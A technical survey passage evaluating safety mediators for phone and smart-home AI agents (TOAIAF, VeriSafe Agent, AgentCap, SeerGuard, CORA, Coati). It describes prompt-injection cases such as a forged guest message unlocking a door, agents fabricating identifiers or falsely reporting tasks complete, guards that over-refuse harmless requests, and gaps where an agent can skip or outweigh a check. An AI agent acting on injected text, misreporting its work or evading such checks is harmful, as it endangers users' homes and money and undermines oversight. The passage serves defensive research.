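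Planning also costs money. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without a guardrail, because the system makes a new plan each time the customer replies. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria was cheaper, at $0.43 against $0.97, because the agent wasted fewer steps. Letting in a guest is more like a Toolathlon task if the owner gives one instruction, and more like the airline task if Sam keeps texting.

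### Blocking unsafe actions is not the same as finishing safely

A mediator could prevent every violation by blocking everything, so Kaptein and colleagues aim to get as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping expected violations within a set limit.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that up to 94% of unsafe actions were intercepted, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocking an action prevents one unsafe step but does not give the agent a safe way to finish the task.

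The finding comes from a single study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026), which tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and shop tasks. In one design, the agent acted freely. In another, the same model also served as a verifier, with the rules in its prompt, and could reject an action and give a reason.

| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
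| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The 94% is the interception rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks. A run counted as unsafe after a single violation. After the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, the system carried out the agent's last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs.

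Safe completion was close to zero without the verifier, and adding the verifier raised it slightly in three of the four settings. The table therefore does not support the survey's use of this study as evidence that enforcement reduces safe completion. The study does show that these agents rarely recovered from a rejection. The designs with a verifier also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, which on a phone would mean slower replies or a larger bill. The survey gives the finding its lowest rating for certainty because nobody has replicated it.

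Soteria's tests provide better evidence that guardrails can reduce safe task completion. Claude Opus 4.6 safely completed 46.5% of the shop tasks with no guardrail, but only 30% to 39% with AgentSpec or either of two other existing guardrails. The tests are also a reason not to apply the 5% figure to stronger models. Across the four models, agents using these three guardrails safely completed 22% to 56% of the airline tasks and 0% to 9% of the longer Toolathlon tasks.

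Most violations in the shop tasks involved customer or order numbers that the model had made up. To prevent this, Sah and colleagues propose a rule about the path, under which the mediator rejects any identifier that did not appear in the result of an earlier call. Soteria has a similar rule that a refund amount must come from the agent's lookup of the reservation. The equivalent for a front door would be to reject a visit number that the agent did not get from the calendar.

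Explaining why an action was blocked can also help the agent. In one of Sah and colleagues' airline runs, the verifier rejected a change to a booking because the agent had not confirmed the passenger's identity, and it listed the documents that would be accepted. The agent asked for them and completed the change safely. Similarly, if a mediator refuses to unlock the door and says that the visitor check is missing, the agent can ask Sam to look into the camera instead of having to guess what was wrong.

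## TOAIAF: a scoring procedure for home and wearable agents

Some harmful actions break no written rule. Suppose a user asks a home agent to cut the electricity bill, and the agent proposes turning off the freezer. The freezer is within the agent's scope, the agent is allowed to turn devices off, and probably nobody wrote a rule about frozen food. A mediator could instead score each proposed action for risk and step in when the score is high enough.

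In an August 2026 preprint, three researchers described TOAIAF, a scoring procedure of this kind for smart homes, wearables and shared spaces. Its developers designed it for households, to cover the time between periodic reviews. So far they have tested the decision procedure only on generated numbers, without a real agent, device or user.

### Three stages

For each proposed action, TOAIAF takes the access the action needs, the access the agent has, and six scores between 0 and 1. Its verdict is allow, warn, request approval, restrict or stop. Whatever the verdict, it also writes an explanation and a log entry. The decision has three stages:

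1. Scope check. If the action needs access outside the agent's authorised scope, TOAIAF stops it.
2. Safety gate. If the safety score is below a threshold, or the privacy risk is above one, TOAIAF restricts the action. If either score is past its threshold by more than a set margin, TOAIAF stops the action.
3. Risk score. TOAIAF combines the scores for goals, safety and privacy into one number. Above a high threshold, it asks the user for approval. Between a low threshold and the high one, it warns. Otherwise it allows the action, unless a separate trust score for the agent is too low, in which case it warns.

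In a weighted total, a good score in one area can make up for a bad one in another. The gate prevents good scores elsewhere from making up for poor safety or privacy. TOAIAF cannot simply allow an action that fails the gate, however reliable the agent has been and however well the action fits the user's goal.

### The six scores

| Score | What it describes | What goes into it |
| --- | --- | --- |
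| Agent Reliability Score (ARS) | How dependably the agent does its tasks | Completed tasks, consistency on repeated requests, and failures over recent interactions |
| Goal Alignment Score (GAS) | How closely the agent's actions follow the user's aim | 1 minus the distance between the agent's actions and a reference set of actions |
| Privacy Risk Index (PRI), where lower is better | The risk to personal information | Exposure, retention, sharing, and what somebody could infer |
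| Explainability Confidence Score (ECS) | How far people can rely on the explanation of a decision | Whether the explanation is faithful and whether people can understand it |
| Safety Compliance Index (SCI) | How often the agent keeps to its policies | 1 minus violations divided by monitored actions |
| Human Oversight Effectiveness Score (HOES) | How well people can control the agent | Response to overrides, valid consent for consequential actions, and speed of escalation to a person |

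The inference term in the privacy score matters for wearables because a watch agent could reveal an illness by sharing a change in sleep and heart rate, even if it never shares a diagnosis.

The agent's overall trust score is a weighted average of four of these: reliability, goal alignment, explainability and human oversight. The risk score uses goal alignment, safety compliance and privacy:

```
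risk = 0.40(1 − GAS) + 0.35(1 − SCI) + 0.25·PRI
```

Some inputs would be hard to collect. TOAIAF's developers want the safety score to count every action the agent considered, including those it did not carry out, so that nobody can improve the score by monitoring less. But a mediator outside the model receives only the action the model finally proposes. To count the others, it would have to rely on the model's written reasoning, which the developers warn may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

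### One decision about the front door

Suppose a message asks the agent to let in a guest whom nobody has verified. The agent has permission to use the lock, so the request passes the scope check. Here are some illustrative scores and thresholds, which do not come from the preprint:

- The action has a goal alignment score of 0.6, a safety score of 0.8 and a privacy risk of 0.3.
- The gate requires a safety score of at least 0.6 and a privacy risk of at most 0.7, with a margin of 0.1 before it stops an action outright.
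- The low risk threshold is 0.25 and the high one is 0.5.

The action passes the gate, and its risk is:

```
risk = 0.40 × (1 − 0.6) + 0.35 × (1 − 0.8) + 0.25 × 0.3
     = 0.16 + 0.07 + 0.075
     = 0.305
```

The verdict is therefore a warning. TOAIAF would ask the owner only if the goal alignment score fell below about 0.11, meaning the action had almost nothing to do with what the user wanted. If the safety and privacy scores were perfect, even a goal alignment score of 0 would give a risk of only 0.40, which is still a warning. Lowering the high threshold to 0.3 would make TOAIAF ask the owner about this unlock, but also about many harmless actions. The developers say the weights and thresholds should depend on where the system is used, so somebody would have to choose them for each product or home.

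With the same numbers, an action with a perfect goal alignment score, no privacy risk and a safety score of only 0.3 would have a risk of 0.245. TOAIAF could allow this action without the gate, but the gate stops it because 0.3 is more than 0.1 below the required safety score of 0.6.

### What a threshold can guarantee

Scores can cover cases that nobody listed in advance, but they give a weaker guarantee than rules about facts a program can check. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) illustrates the difference with an assistant that handles email and payments. A mediator can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient exactly, because it can add up the amounts. It can also block all messages after the user revokes access. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers can't be enforced as exactly, because something has to judge whether the text contains personal information,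 and that judgment will sometimes be wrong.

A fallible judge gives each action a score, and the designer chooses the threshold for blocking. Ray shows that, for any rate of missed actions the designer will tolerate, the available information sets a minimum rate of false restrictions. No formula or combination of judges can go below that minimum using the same information. If a text from the real Sam and a text from an impostor produce the same scores, changing the weights won't separate them, but additional information, such as a picture from the doorbell camera, might.

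Calibrating a threshold on labelled examples can cap the share of violations it misses at a chosen level. But Ray notes that the only threshold that meets the target may be one that blocks everything. The guarantee also depends on future violations resembling the labelled ones, and an attacker has every reason to make theirs different.

### One hundred generated scenarios

TOAIAF's developers generated 100 scenarios from templates: 40 in smart homes, 30 on wearables and 30 in shared spaces. Forty scenarios were harmless, and the other 60 belonged to five categories of risk. They compared TOAIAF with a system that had no controls and allowed every action, and with a filter that blocked requests containing certain keywords.

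| Scenarios | Total | Flagged by keyword filter | Flagged by TOAIAF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe actions, such as disabling a safety device | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Privacy risks, such as sharing sensitive data without consent | 13 | 3 | 12 |
| Permitted actions that diverge from the user's goal | 13 | 0 | 12 |
| Prompt injections requesting an action within scope | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| Actions needing more access than the agent has | 11 | 3 | 11 |
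| Harmless actions (false restrictions) | 40 | 0 | 0 |

"Flagged" means any verdict other than allow, including a warning.

The developers did not analyze the scenarios to score them, but drew each scenario's scores at random from bell curves whose averages they had chosen for its category. An action that diverged from the user's goal, for example, tended to get a low goal alignment score because the developers had set a low average for that category. They gave the curves a standard deviation of 0.12 so that the categories would overlap and the procedure could fail.

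The results therefore depend heavily on how far apart the developers set the average scores for harmless and misaligned actions. If harmless actions averaged 0.85 on goal alignment and misaligned ones averaged 0.40, a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about 3% of each group. If the misaligned actions averaged 0.70 instead, a threshold at the new midpoint would misclassify about 27%. Determining which gap is more realistic would require scores computed from a real agent's behaviour.

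The comparison with the keyword filter is also uneven, because TOAIAF used scores that already depended on the correct category, while the filter used only the wording of the request. Few actions that diverge from a user's goal contain an alarming word. TOAIAF's higher detection rates show that its formula gives sensible results when the scores are informative, but not that a device could produce such scores.

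Even for scenarios generated in the same way, zero false restrictions out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7.2%, at 95% confidence. This limit comes from a formula that Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. With *n* patients, the upper limit on the side effect's true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). In a home where the agent proposes 200 actions a day, a 7% rate would mean 14 false restrictions a day. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 harmless scenarios without a false restriction.

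By the same formula, a perfect detection rate of 11 out of 11 is compatible with missing up to about 24% of such actions. The developers report a 95% interval of 100% to 100%, which they obtained by repeatedly resampling their own results. This interval understates the uncertainty because resampling a list of only successes can never produce a failure.

Each decision took an average of about 0.002 milliseconds on an ordinary server, but this measurement covers only the arithmetic. Working out the scores would take far longer, especially on a watch.

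### Removing one part at a time

To find out what each part contributed, TOAIAF's developers removed parts of the procedure and repeated the test. Removing the safety gate changed nothing. TOAIAF still flagged 23 of the 24 unsafe or privacy-risk scenarios. Their safety scores were generally low enough to raise the risk score as well, so the third stage flagged whatever the gate would have caught. Removing the scope check changed nothing either. TOAIAF still flagged all 11 actions that needed too much access, because their low safety scores failed the gate.

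The gate may still be useful despite these results, partly because the test counted a warning and a stop as the same result. With the illustrative thresholds above, an action with a goal alignment score of 0.8, a safety score of 0.4 and a privacy risk of 0.2 would fail the gate, and TOAIAF would stop it. Without the gate, the action's risk would be 0.34 and TOAIAF would only issue a warning. The test would count both outcomes as flagged, but only the stop would block the action.

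The developers acknowledge that the scenarios did not test the gate's main purpose, catching an unsafe action by an agent that scores well on everything else. They plan to add such cases, along with requests that exceed the agent's scope but have acceptable safety and privacy scores. For now, they attribute TOAIAF's advantage over the keyword filter to the risk score in the third stage.

TOAIAF flagged 47 of 49 risky scenarios with the human-oversight score and 48 without it. A difference of one scenario is too small to matter by itself, but a high human-oversight score can raise the trust score enough to prevent a warning. For example, if an agent's other three scores give a trust score of 0.57 and the threshold is 0.60, TOAIAF warns. Adding a human-oversight score of 0.80, at the developers' weight of 0.35, raises the trust score to about 0.65, and TOAIAF no longer warns.

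A family that responds quickly to alerts could therefore receive fewer of them. The family's ability to step in is a good reason to ask them, but it does little to show whether the proposed action is safe. The developers plan to reconsider the weight. A simpler option would be to leave human oversight out of the trust score and use it only to decide how to reach the owner.

### The warning that did not keep the door closed

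The developers also built a prototype that connected TOAIAF to a simulated home, with a simple rule-based program in place of a language-model agent. In one demonstration, the agent received an injected instruction to unlock the front door for an unverified guest. TOAIAF issued and logged a warning, but the simulated door still unlocked.

This would count as a success in the main test because TOAIAF flagged the action. The reported detection rates combine warnings with the other verdicts, so they do not show how many of the 58 flagged actions would have gone ahead. A warning can work for a lamp, which the owner can switch off again, but it comes too late for a door.

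Other systems define warnings in the same way. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker that gives each tool call one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or review. Actions with a warning go ahead, while review sends the decision to a person or a second policy. The verdict defaults to review if the checker fails or cannot reach its language-model judge. An AgentSpec rule like the one for unverified guests would also have left the decision to the owner.

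The TOAIAF paper proposes a minimum verdict for physically irreversible actions. If the minimum for unlocking a door were "request approval", the risk score could make the verdict stricter but never weaker. The tested version does not include this rule, because adding it would have required repeating all the experiments.

The minimum would also apply when the score was low, so the owner would have to approve Sam's visit even if everything about it looked normal. A designer could turn only warnings into questions for the owner and let low-risk unlocks proceed. That would save the owner some taps, but an attacker would only have to make the unlock look ordinary, so the stricter version seems better for most homes. The minimum should also cover payments and sent messages, although households send messages much more often than they unlock doors.

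Some evidence suggests that people want checks to depend on the action. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 participants use one general-purpose agent for several tasks and rate how much they trusted it and how much they wanted to approve its actions. The average preference for approval was 4.65 for drafting an email, where participants worried that the agent might act without permission, and between 2.50 and 2.85 for three advisory or low-stakes tasks. Participants trusted the agent most and wanted approval least when it only recommended something. The study is small and measured stated preferences, but its results give some reason not to use a single trust score for everything an agent does.

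### How a good record can vouch for a bad action

Several of TOAIAF's scores describe the agent's past behaviour. Reliability covers recent tasks, safety compliance is a rate of violations, and human oversight describes how people and the agent have interacted. An agent with an excellent record can still propose a dangerous action, especially after reading a prompt injection.

By the definition above, a home agent that has considered 6,000 actions in a month and broken a policy once has a safety score of 1 − 1/6,000, or about 0.9998. If it then proposes to unlock the door for a burglar and TOAIAF counts this as a second violation, the score falls only to about 0.9997. No plausible threshold would separate those two numbers, so the gate would not stop the unlock. TOAIAF gives older behaviour less weight as a session goes on, which would make the score respond faster, but a run of recent harmless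 actions could still outweigh one bad proposal.

The generated test did not expose this problem because it assigned low safety scores directly to unsafe scenarios. It effectively treated the score as describing the proposed action, although the score is defined as describing the record. To work as intended, the gate would need a safety score for this unlock in these circumstances.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for assigning tasks to agents, likewise argues for considering an agent's current state in relation to the task, not only its reputation. A home agent would earn most of its reputation by controlling lights and thermostats, which is weak evidence of how it handles strangers at the door.

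Alternatively, a system can take permissions away from an agent with a poor record without letting a good record make up for a failed check. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that authorises each tool call separately, and only if it meets seven conditions, one of which is based on the agent's trust score. The others include a permitted purpose, the required earlier permissions, and an acceptable source for sensitive details such as the recipient of a payment. If the recipient's name appears in a document the agent has read but not in the user's request or other trusted information, the system refuses the payment even if the agent's trust score is perfect.

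By default, an agent's trust score starts at 0.8. Each anomaly, such as a denied request, multiplies the score by 0.7, and each normal outcome moves it 1% of the way to 1. Three anomalies in a row reduce the starting score to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274, and after the third the agent loses all its permissions. The sample policy for payments requires a score of at least 0.8, so a single anomaly at the starting score would block payments until about 79 normal outcomes had restored it. An agent that takes 200 actions a day could recover in less than half a day.

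These numbers are still somewhat arbitrary. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao varied the settings, the agent lost all its permissions after anywhere from one to ten anomalies. But their system depends less on getting the score right, because the other six conditions apply whatever the score is. In tests with GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo and another collection of prompt injections, no attack succeeded. That result depends on the policy's author correctly marking which sources to trust.

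Unlike the reliability and safety scores, TOAIAF's goal alignment score depends on what the agent is doing now. TOAIAF suggests measuring the distance between the agent's sequence of actions and a reference sequence, for example by counting the steps that would have to change to make them match. This can hide a serious mistake in a long task. If an agent gets nine steps right and then pays the wrong person, one step in ten differs, so the score is 0.9 and the mistake adds only 0.04 to the risk. To avoid this, the measure would have to give the payment much more weight than the earlier steps.

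A forged message can also leave the sequence of actions unchanged. If the user asked the agent to let Sam in and an impostor writes "It's Sam, I'm outside", the agent may check the calendar, unlock the door and reply, just as it should if Sam were really there. TOAIAF's injection scenarios did not include attackers who tried to keep the goal alignment score high, which its developers list as a limitation.

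### Testing with real agents and homes

TOAIAF's developers plan to replace the generated values with the behaviour of real language-model agents, then test the system in a physical smart home and with users. They also plan to use existing sets of test tasks. Two of these, both for smart homes, indicate how difficult the remaining work would be.

*SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 language models could recognise when something was wrong in a home, such as a lock left open while the user was away or a tap that had been running for too long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct in 66.1% of cases that a model could judge from a single snapshot of the home and 57.8% of those that required following a sequence of events. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably too low for current ones. They do show that a device has to work out the safety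 score for a home's present state, and that this introduces errors the generated test did not measure.

*SMH-Bench* (2026), from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, gives agents 1,100 tasks in a simulated home that responds to their commands. The largest home has 135 devices. After each control task, the simulator checks whether the right devices have reached the right state and whether the others are unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, completing about 85% of the tasks, but none of the 13 models completed more than 71% of the tasks that involved setting up automations. The tasks measure competence, so TOAIAF would also need tasks in which the agent could cause harm.

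Such a test would also show how an agent responds to a verdict, which isolated scenarios cannot. If TOAIAF stops an agent from unlocking the front door, the agent might ask the owner for help or try the garage door instead. Ray shows that when blocking changes what the agent proposes next, runs without blocking may not predict how safe or useful the whole system will be.

*SMH-Bench* can score an agent's work because its developers recorded the correct outcome for each request. In a home, a device would have only the user's request, and would have to work out from it what the agent ought to do before computing a goal alignment score.

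## VeriSafe Agent: checking phone actions against the user's instruction

To judge whether an action fits what the user wants, a mediator needs a version of the user's goal that a program can check. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Im and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriSafe Agent, which produces one by having a language model translate each instruction into logical rules. The system then compares the agent's actions with those rules before the phone carries them out. A team led by researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, built it for screen automation, in which an agent operates an app by reading its screen and producing taps and text.

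### Why a tap is hard to judge

A mediator can read a request such as "unlock, front door", but with screen automation the proposed action may be only "tap 540 pixels across and 1,820 down". Depending on the app and the screen, the button at that spot could reserve a table, cancel a reservation or close an advertisement.

Earlier designs used a second language model to review the agent's taps, either before or after they happened. After a tap, the reviewer can use the new screen, but by then the message has been sent or the money transferred. Reviewing beforehand requires the model to predict what the tap will do, which Lee and colleagues call the forward assessment problem. They suspect that this is at least as hard as choosing the tap. Using a model to review every step also adds a chance of error each time.

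VeriSafe Agent has the app report what a tap would change. An app's code determines what its buttons do, so its developer can add a few lines of code to report that change.

### From a sentence to a blocked tap

The paper's running example is "Reserve restaurant R before 7 PM", with the condition that the agent should do nothing if the restaurant is full.

The app's developer first lists the states that matter and gives each one a name, a description and variables. A restaurant app might have a state called `RestaurantInfo` with the variable `name`. The developer also attaches code to the relevant buttons. When the agent taps the search button, this code runs before the app's own code and reports the name entered in the search box.

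GPT-4o then receives the user's instruction and the list of states, and writes these rules:

```
R1: RestaurantInfo(name = "R") and
    ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available = true)
    → Reserve

R2: Reserve and ReserveResult(success = true)
    → Done

R3: RestaurantInfo(name = "R") and
    ReserveInfo(date = today, time < 19:00, available ≠ true)
    → Done
```

R1 states what must be true before the agent reserves a table. Under R2, the task is done when the app confirms the reservation, and under R3, it is also done if no table is available. Any condition on a variable the app has not yet reported counts as false, so the agent can't satisfy R3 by giving up before checking for a table.

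An ordinary program checks the form of the rules. For example, it would reject a rule that required a restaurant's name to be at least 100. A second model then translates the rules back into English, and a third compares the result with the original instruction. If the two differ, GPT-4o writes the rules again.

Suppose the agent types "S" into the search box and taps the search button. The developer's code intercepts the tap and reports that it would set `name` to "S". The verifier finds that this conflicts with R1, discards the tap and warns the agent. If the agent proposes the same tap again, the verifier lets it through, because a mismatch can be a normal step on the way to the right result. For instance, an agent buying three apples may have to add them to the basket one at a time.

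The agent now picks a free table at restaurant S for 6 p.m. today and taps the button to reserve it. This tap would achieve one of the objectives in the rules, so every condition in R1 must hold. The date, time and availability are fine, but the restaurant name is still wrong. The verifier blocks the tap and lists the unmet condition so that the agent can go back and search for R. If the agent repeats the tap instead, the verifier blocks it again.

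### Results on 300 instructions

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 300 instructions for 18 widely used apps. Half of the instructions matched a recorded sequence of actions. For the other half, they kept the recorded actions but changed a detail of the instruction, for example from top-selling books to newly released ones, so the verifier should flag a mismatch. Of the 150 matching instructions, 125 came from an existing collection and took 5.67 steps on average. The researchers wrote the other 25 to be harder, and these took 19.16 steps on average.

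The system's verdicts were correct for 94.3% of instructions when it translated each one from scratch. When it also had a stored list of the states likely to matter for that instruction, accuracy rose to 98.33%, with a false positive rate of 2.7% and a false negative rate of 0.7%. These later results are more optimistic because the researchers assumed that the list already existed.

Both error rates are per instruction, not per tap. They correspond to four false alarms on the 150 matching instructions and one miss on the 150 altered ones, so 295 of the 300 verdicts were correct. The false-alarm rate already covers all the steps in a task, so there is no reason to multiply it for longer tasks. If the 2.7% applied to each tap, a 19-step task would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. At the reported rate, a person who gave the agent ten instructions a day would get a false alarm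 about twice a week. The miss rate is less certain, since one miss in 150 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence.

GPT-4o also reviewed actions in the two designs the researchers used for comparison. The design that reviewed actions before they ran raised false alarms on 60% of the harder matching instructions. The one that reviewed them afterwards did about as well as VeriSafe Agent on the simple instructions but much worse on the harder ones.

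The researchers then had a phone agent attempt the 25 harder tasks. It completed 10 without help, 19 with VeriSafe Agent, and 23 when VeriSafe Agent also had the stored list. With either of the model reviewers, the agent still failed all 15 tasks that it had failed without help.

Much of this gain probably came from guiding the agent rather than preventing harm, since the system also turns the rules into a checklist and tells the agent which conditions it has already met. In one task, the agent had to upvote a comment on Reddit but kept switching the vote on and off because it had lost track of having voted. With the checklist, it finished the task.

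### How much of the check is deterministic

Lee and colleagues describe their verification as deterministic, in contrast to having a model assess each action. The verifier does apply its rules by fixed logic, but a language model writes those rules and can write different ones for the same sentence on different occasions. Repeating the process several times and taking a majority vote raised accuracy on the harder instructions to 96% without the stored list and 100% with it, which would not have happened if the translations had always been the same.

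A translation can also match the user's sentence but miss what the user meant. R1 would allow a table at 9 a.m., because that is before 7 p.m. R3 would count the task as done once the agent found that 6:30 was full, even if a table was available at 6:00. Translating the rules back into English might not reveal either problem, because "before 7 PM" would match the original wording.

The comparison, too, relies partly on estimates rather than logic alone. People write the same thing in different ways, such as "Jan 01" and "January 1st", so another model scores how similar two pieces of text are in meaning, and the system treats them as equal if the score is above 0.7. The system might therefore mistake one branch of a restaurant for another, or one contact for another with a similar name.

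A more serious weakness is that the agent decides when the strict check applies. The verifier requires every condition to hold only when the agent has marked an action as critical. The researchers rely on the agent's prompt to get it to mark these actions. If the agent taps the reservation button without marking the tap, it gets at most a warning, which it can override by trying again. This fails Anderson's 1972 requirement that a program be unable to skip the monitor. The developer already attaches code to the button and could mark it as critical there, which would remove the agent's choice.

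VeriSafe Agent partly protects against prompt injection. It writes the rules from the user's instruction before the agent reads anything in the app, so malicious instructions in a restaurant review cannot change them. But the rules cover only what the user asked for. If the review led the agent to open a messaging app and text the user's contacts, none of the three rules would apply to that action.

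### The developer's share of the work

The researchers estimate that developers would need to add about 10 lines of code per app, though they also give a figure of 5 to 10 lines per state, which would be much more for an app with dozens of states. They did not have the source code of the commercial apps they tested, so they annotated the screens by hand to imitate developers' annotations. The results therefore show how well the method works when its designers write the annotations, and other developers may do worse. According to Lee and colleagues, overly detailed states cause false alarms, and overly coarse ones let errors through.

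If an app's developer hasn't added code to report what the app is doing, the verifier has nothing to compare with the rules. Developers willing to write code for agents might prefer to offer functions that an agent can call by name instead of tapping the screen.

Even a careful developer can report only what the app has on record. For a lock app, that doesn't solve the problem of verifying the guest.

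### Predicting the effect with a model

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger. They would probably translate instructions more reliably. They might also be better at judging a tap without the developer's help, a task VeriSafe Agent was designed to avoid.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured this in *OS-Oracle* by comparing models' verdicts on individual actions with people's labels of right or wrong. On phone screens, GPT-4o was correct 62.8% of the time and GPT-5 69.2%. A small model the researchers trained for this task reached 70.8%. These rates are per action, so they compound over a task. A reviewer that was correct 70.8% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all the steps of a ten-step task correctly only about 3% of the time. When GPT-4o reviewed an agent's actions in advance and made the agent redo the ones it rejected, the agent tended to do worse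 than with no reviewer.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that VeriSafe Agent's strict rules make it inflexible when an instruction is ambiguous. Their system, *SeerGuard*, uses a trained model that receives the current screen and the proposed action, describes the next screen in words and labels the action safe or unsafe. The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 72.7% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for people. Each check took about 1.7 seconds.

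The paper scores SeerGuard with weighted combinations of four rates, so the separate rates given here are calculated from those scores. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, SeerGuard cut the share of high-risk tasks that the agent carried out from 46% to 16%. It also raised the share of low-risk tasks that the agent refused from 0% to 26%, and lowered the share it completed from 93% to 69%. Most users would probably switch off a guard that refused a quarter of their low-risk requests.

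In a separate test on recorded runs, SeerGuard's model flagged 79.4% of the unsafe runs, and 66.4% of the runs it flagged were unsafe. A flag counted even if it came at the wrong step. The researchers also scored how close the first flag came to the first unsafe action, on a scale where 1 is exact and 0 is five or more steps away. The average was 0.36, so many flags may have come too late to stop the unsafe action.

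*CORA*, by Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), lets the user limit how often the agent executes harmful steps. A model gives each proposed tap a risk score, and the system executes taps that score below a threshold. For the rest, a second model decides whether to ask the user, have the agent reconsider or abandon the task. The researchers use labelled examples to choose the threshold so that the expected share of steps that are both harmful and executed stays within the user's limit, provided future steps resemble the examples.

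The limit is less protective than it sounds because it is a share of all the steps the agent proposes. If fewer than 1% of those steps are harmful, letting every step through already meets a 1% limit. If a household agent proposes one harmful action in 6,000, reducing the harm tenfold would require a limit of one in 60,000. By CORA's formula, the researchers would need at least 59,999 labelled steps to set any threshold for that limit.

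On the researchers' own set of harmless phone tasks, CORA interrupted only 0.42% of steps. On an outside collection of recorded runs, it caught 76.5% of the unsafe runs but also flagged 53.9% of the safe ones. Part of the gap in false alarms may arise because the first figure counts steps and the second counts whole runs, each of which has many chances to trigger one. But 0.42% per step would add up to only about 4% over ten steps, so the outside runs were probably also harder for CORA to classify.

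None of these percentages is directly comparable with VeriSafe Agent's 98.33%. VeriSafe Agent had hand-made reports of what each tap would do, and it was tested only on whether the actions matched the instruction. The newer systems had only the screen to work from, and those from Yu et al. and Feng et al. also had to recognise harm in instructions that looked innocent.

### Coati: checking before and after the tap

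Predicting is harder than looking, so some designers check mainly after the action. *VisCritic* (2026) recommends this as the default, because it lets the system compare real screenshots and avoid errors from a predicted one. *Coati*, which Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) released in November 2026, does some of each. It is an agent that people install on an Android phone as an app. It reads and operates other apps through Android's accessibility service, so their developers don't have to add anything. (Google Play restricts autonomous use of that service, and the researchers distribute Coati as source code instead.)

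Coati runs local safety checks before a tap and leaves permission and installation dialogs to the user. It also has a gate for buttons whose labels suggest a commitment, such as "submit", "send" or "pay". When a small, fast model is choosing Coati's steps, the gate sends the screenshot to another model and asks whether it shows every value the task requires. In one test, the user wanted three copies of an item, and the agent was about to order two. The gate caught the error, and a larger model corrected the quantity before the order went through.

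If the gate cannot complete its check, for example because the model does not respond, the tap goes ahead. Blocking the tap, as Fatmi's design would, is safer for a payment. The gate also depends on the button's label, so it might miss a final checkout button that says only "Continue". The order is a single case, and Coati's main benchmark does not test the gate, because the researchers ran the benchmark with the larger model choosing every step.

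After a tap, Coati compares the old and new screens to decide whether the action worked, did nothing, led somewhere wrong or had some other unexpected effect. If it can't tell, it looks again instead of assuming the action worked. When the agent claims to have finished, another check compares the claim with the last screen from each app involved.

On 116 standard phone tasks, Coati without these checks reported 112 as complete, but 9 of those (8.0%) were not. With the checks, 16 of the 299 tasks it reported as complete over three rounds (5.4%) were not. Chance could explain a difference of that size. The 61 completion claims that the final check rejected are better evidence for the checks, because the agent went on to complete 40 of those tasks and reported the other 21 as failures.

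Some errors do not show on the screen. In two runs, the phone's camera did not respond to Coati's taps, and the final check accepted the task anyway because a viewfinder looks the same before and after a photo. An earlier version hid one of six sold items in a marketplace app but reported hiding all six. The other five were further down the list, so the check of the final screen missed them. Coati now records which items it has handled and whether it reached the end of the list.

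A check before the tap and a check after it protect against different mistakes:

| Mistake | Check before the tap | Check after the tap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending money or a message to the wrong person | Can prevent it | Can only report it |
| Ordering the wrong number of copies | Can prevent it | Can report it, and perhaps cancel the order |
| Changing the wrong setting | Can prevent it | Can find it and change it back |
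| Tapping a button that does not respond | Usually cannot predict it | Can find it and try again |
| Reporting an unfinished task as complete | Does not apply | Can reject the report |

Taps that have no effect are common enough to need their own check. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, cite a study of 1,265 phone tasks in which 72.3% of failures were timeouts caused by repeating an action that had no effect. They trained an agent to predict what each action will change and then compare the prediction with the next screen. During training, the penalty for wrongly claiming success was four times the penalty for wrongly reporting failure.

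A check after one tap can also prevent harm from the next. If the agent opens a chat with the wrong Sam, a check of the new screen will catch the mistake before the agent sends anything. This works only when the harmless steps come first. If a lock app has an unlock button on its opening screen, there is no step between opening the app and unlocking the door, so the check has to come before the agent taps the button.

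## Gemini on Android: permitted apps and user confirmation

Google's Gemini assistant can operate other companies' Android apps for a user. It opens an app on a virtual screen in the background, then taps and types to carry out a task such as booking a ride or ordering food. Google calls this feature screen automation and launched it in March 2026 with six apps, including Uber and Starbucks. *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026) counts 114 permitted apps as of 12 November, plus 20 that appeared only on phones running a test version of Android.

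Google limits which apps Gemini can open and leaves the riskiest steps to the user. App developers don't have to add code describing what each button does, whereas VeriSafe Agent would require them to.

### Which apps Gemini can open

Google has not published the list. Siddiqui found it on phones running Android 17. The phones receive it from Google's servers, so Google can add an app without the user installing an update. Each entry pairs an app's package name with the certificate its developer uses to sign it, so a fake Uber app that copied only the package name would not qualify. The Indian delivery app Zomato is on the list and works with Gemini, but Gemini can't operate its unlisted rival Swiggy.

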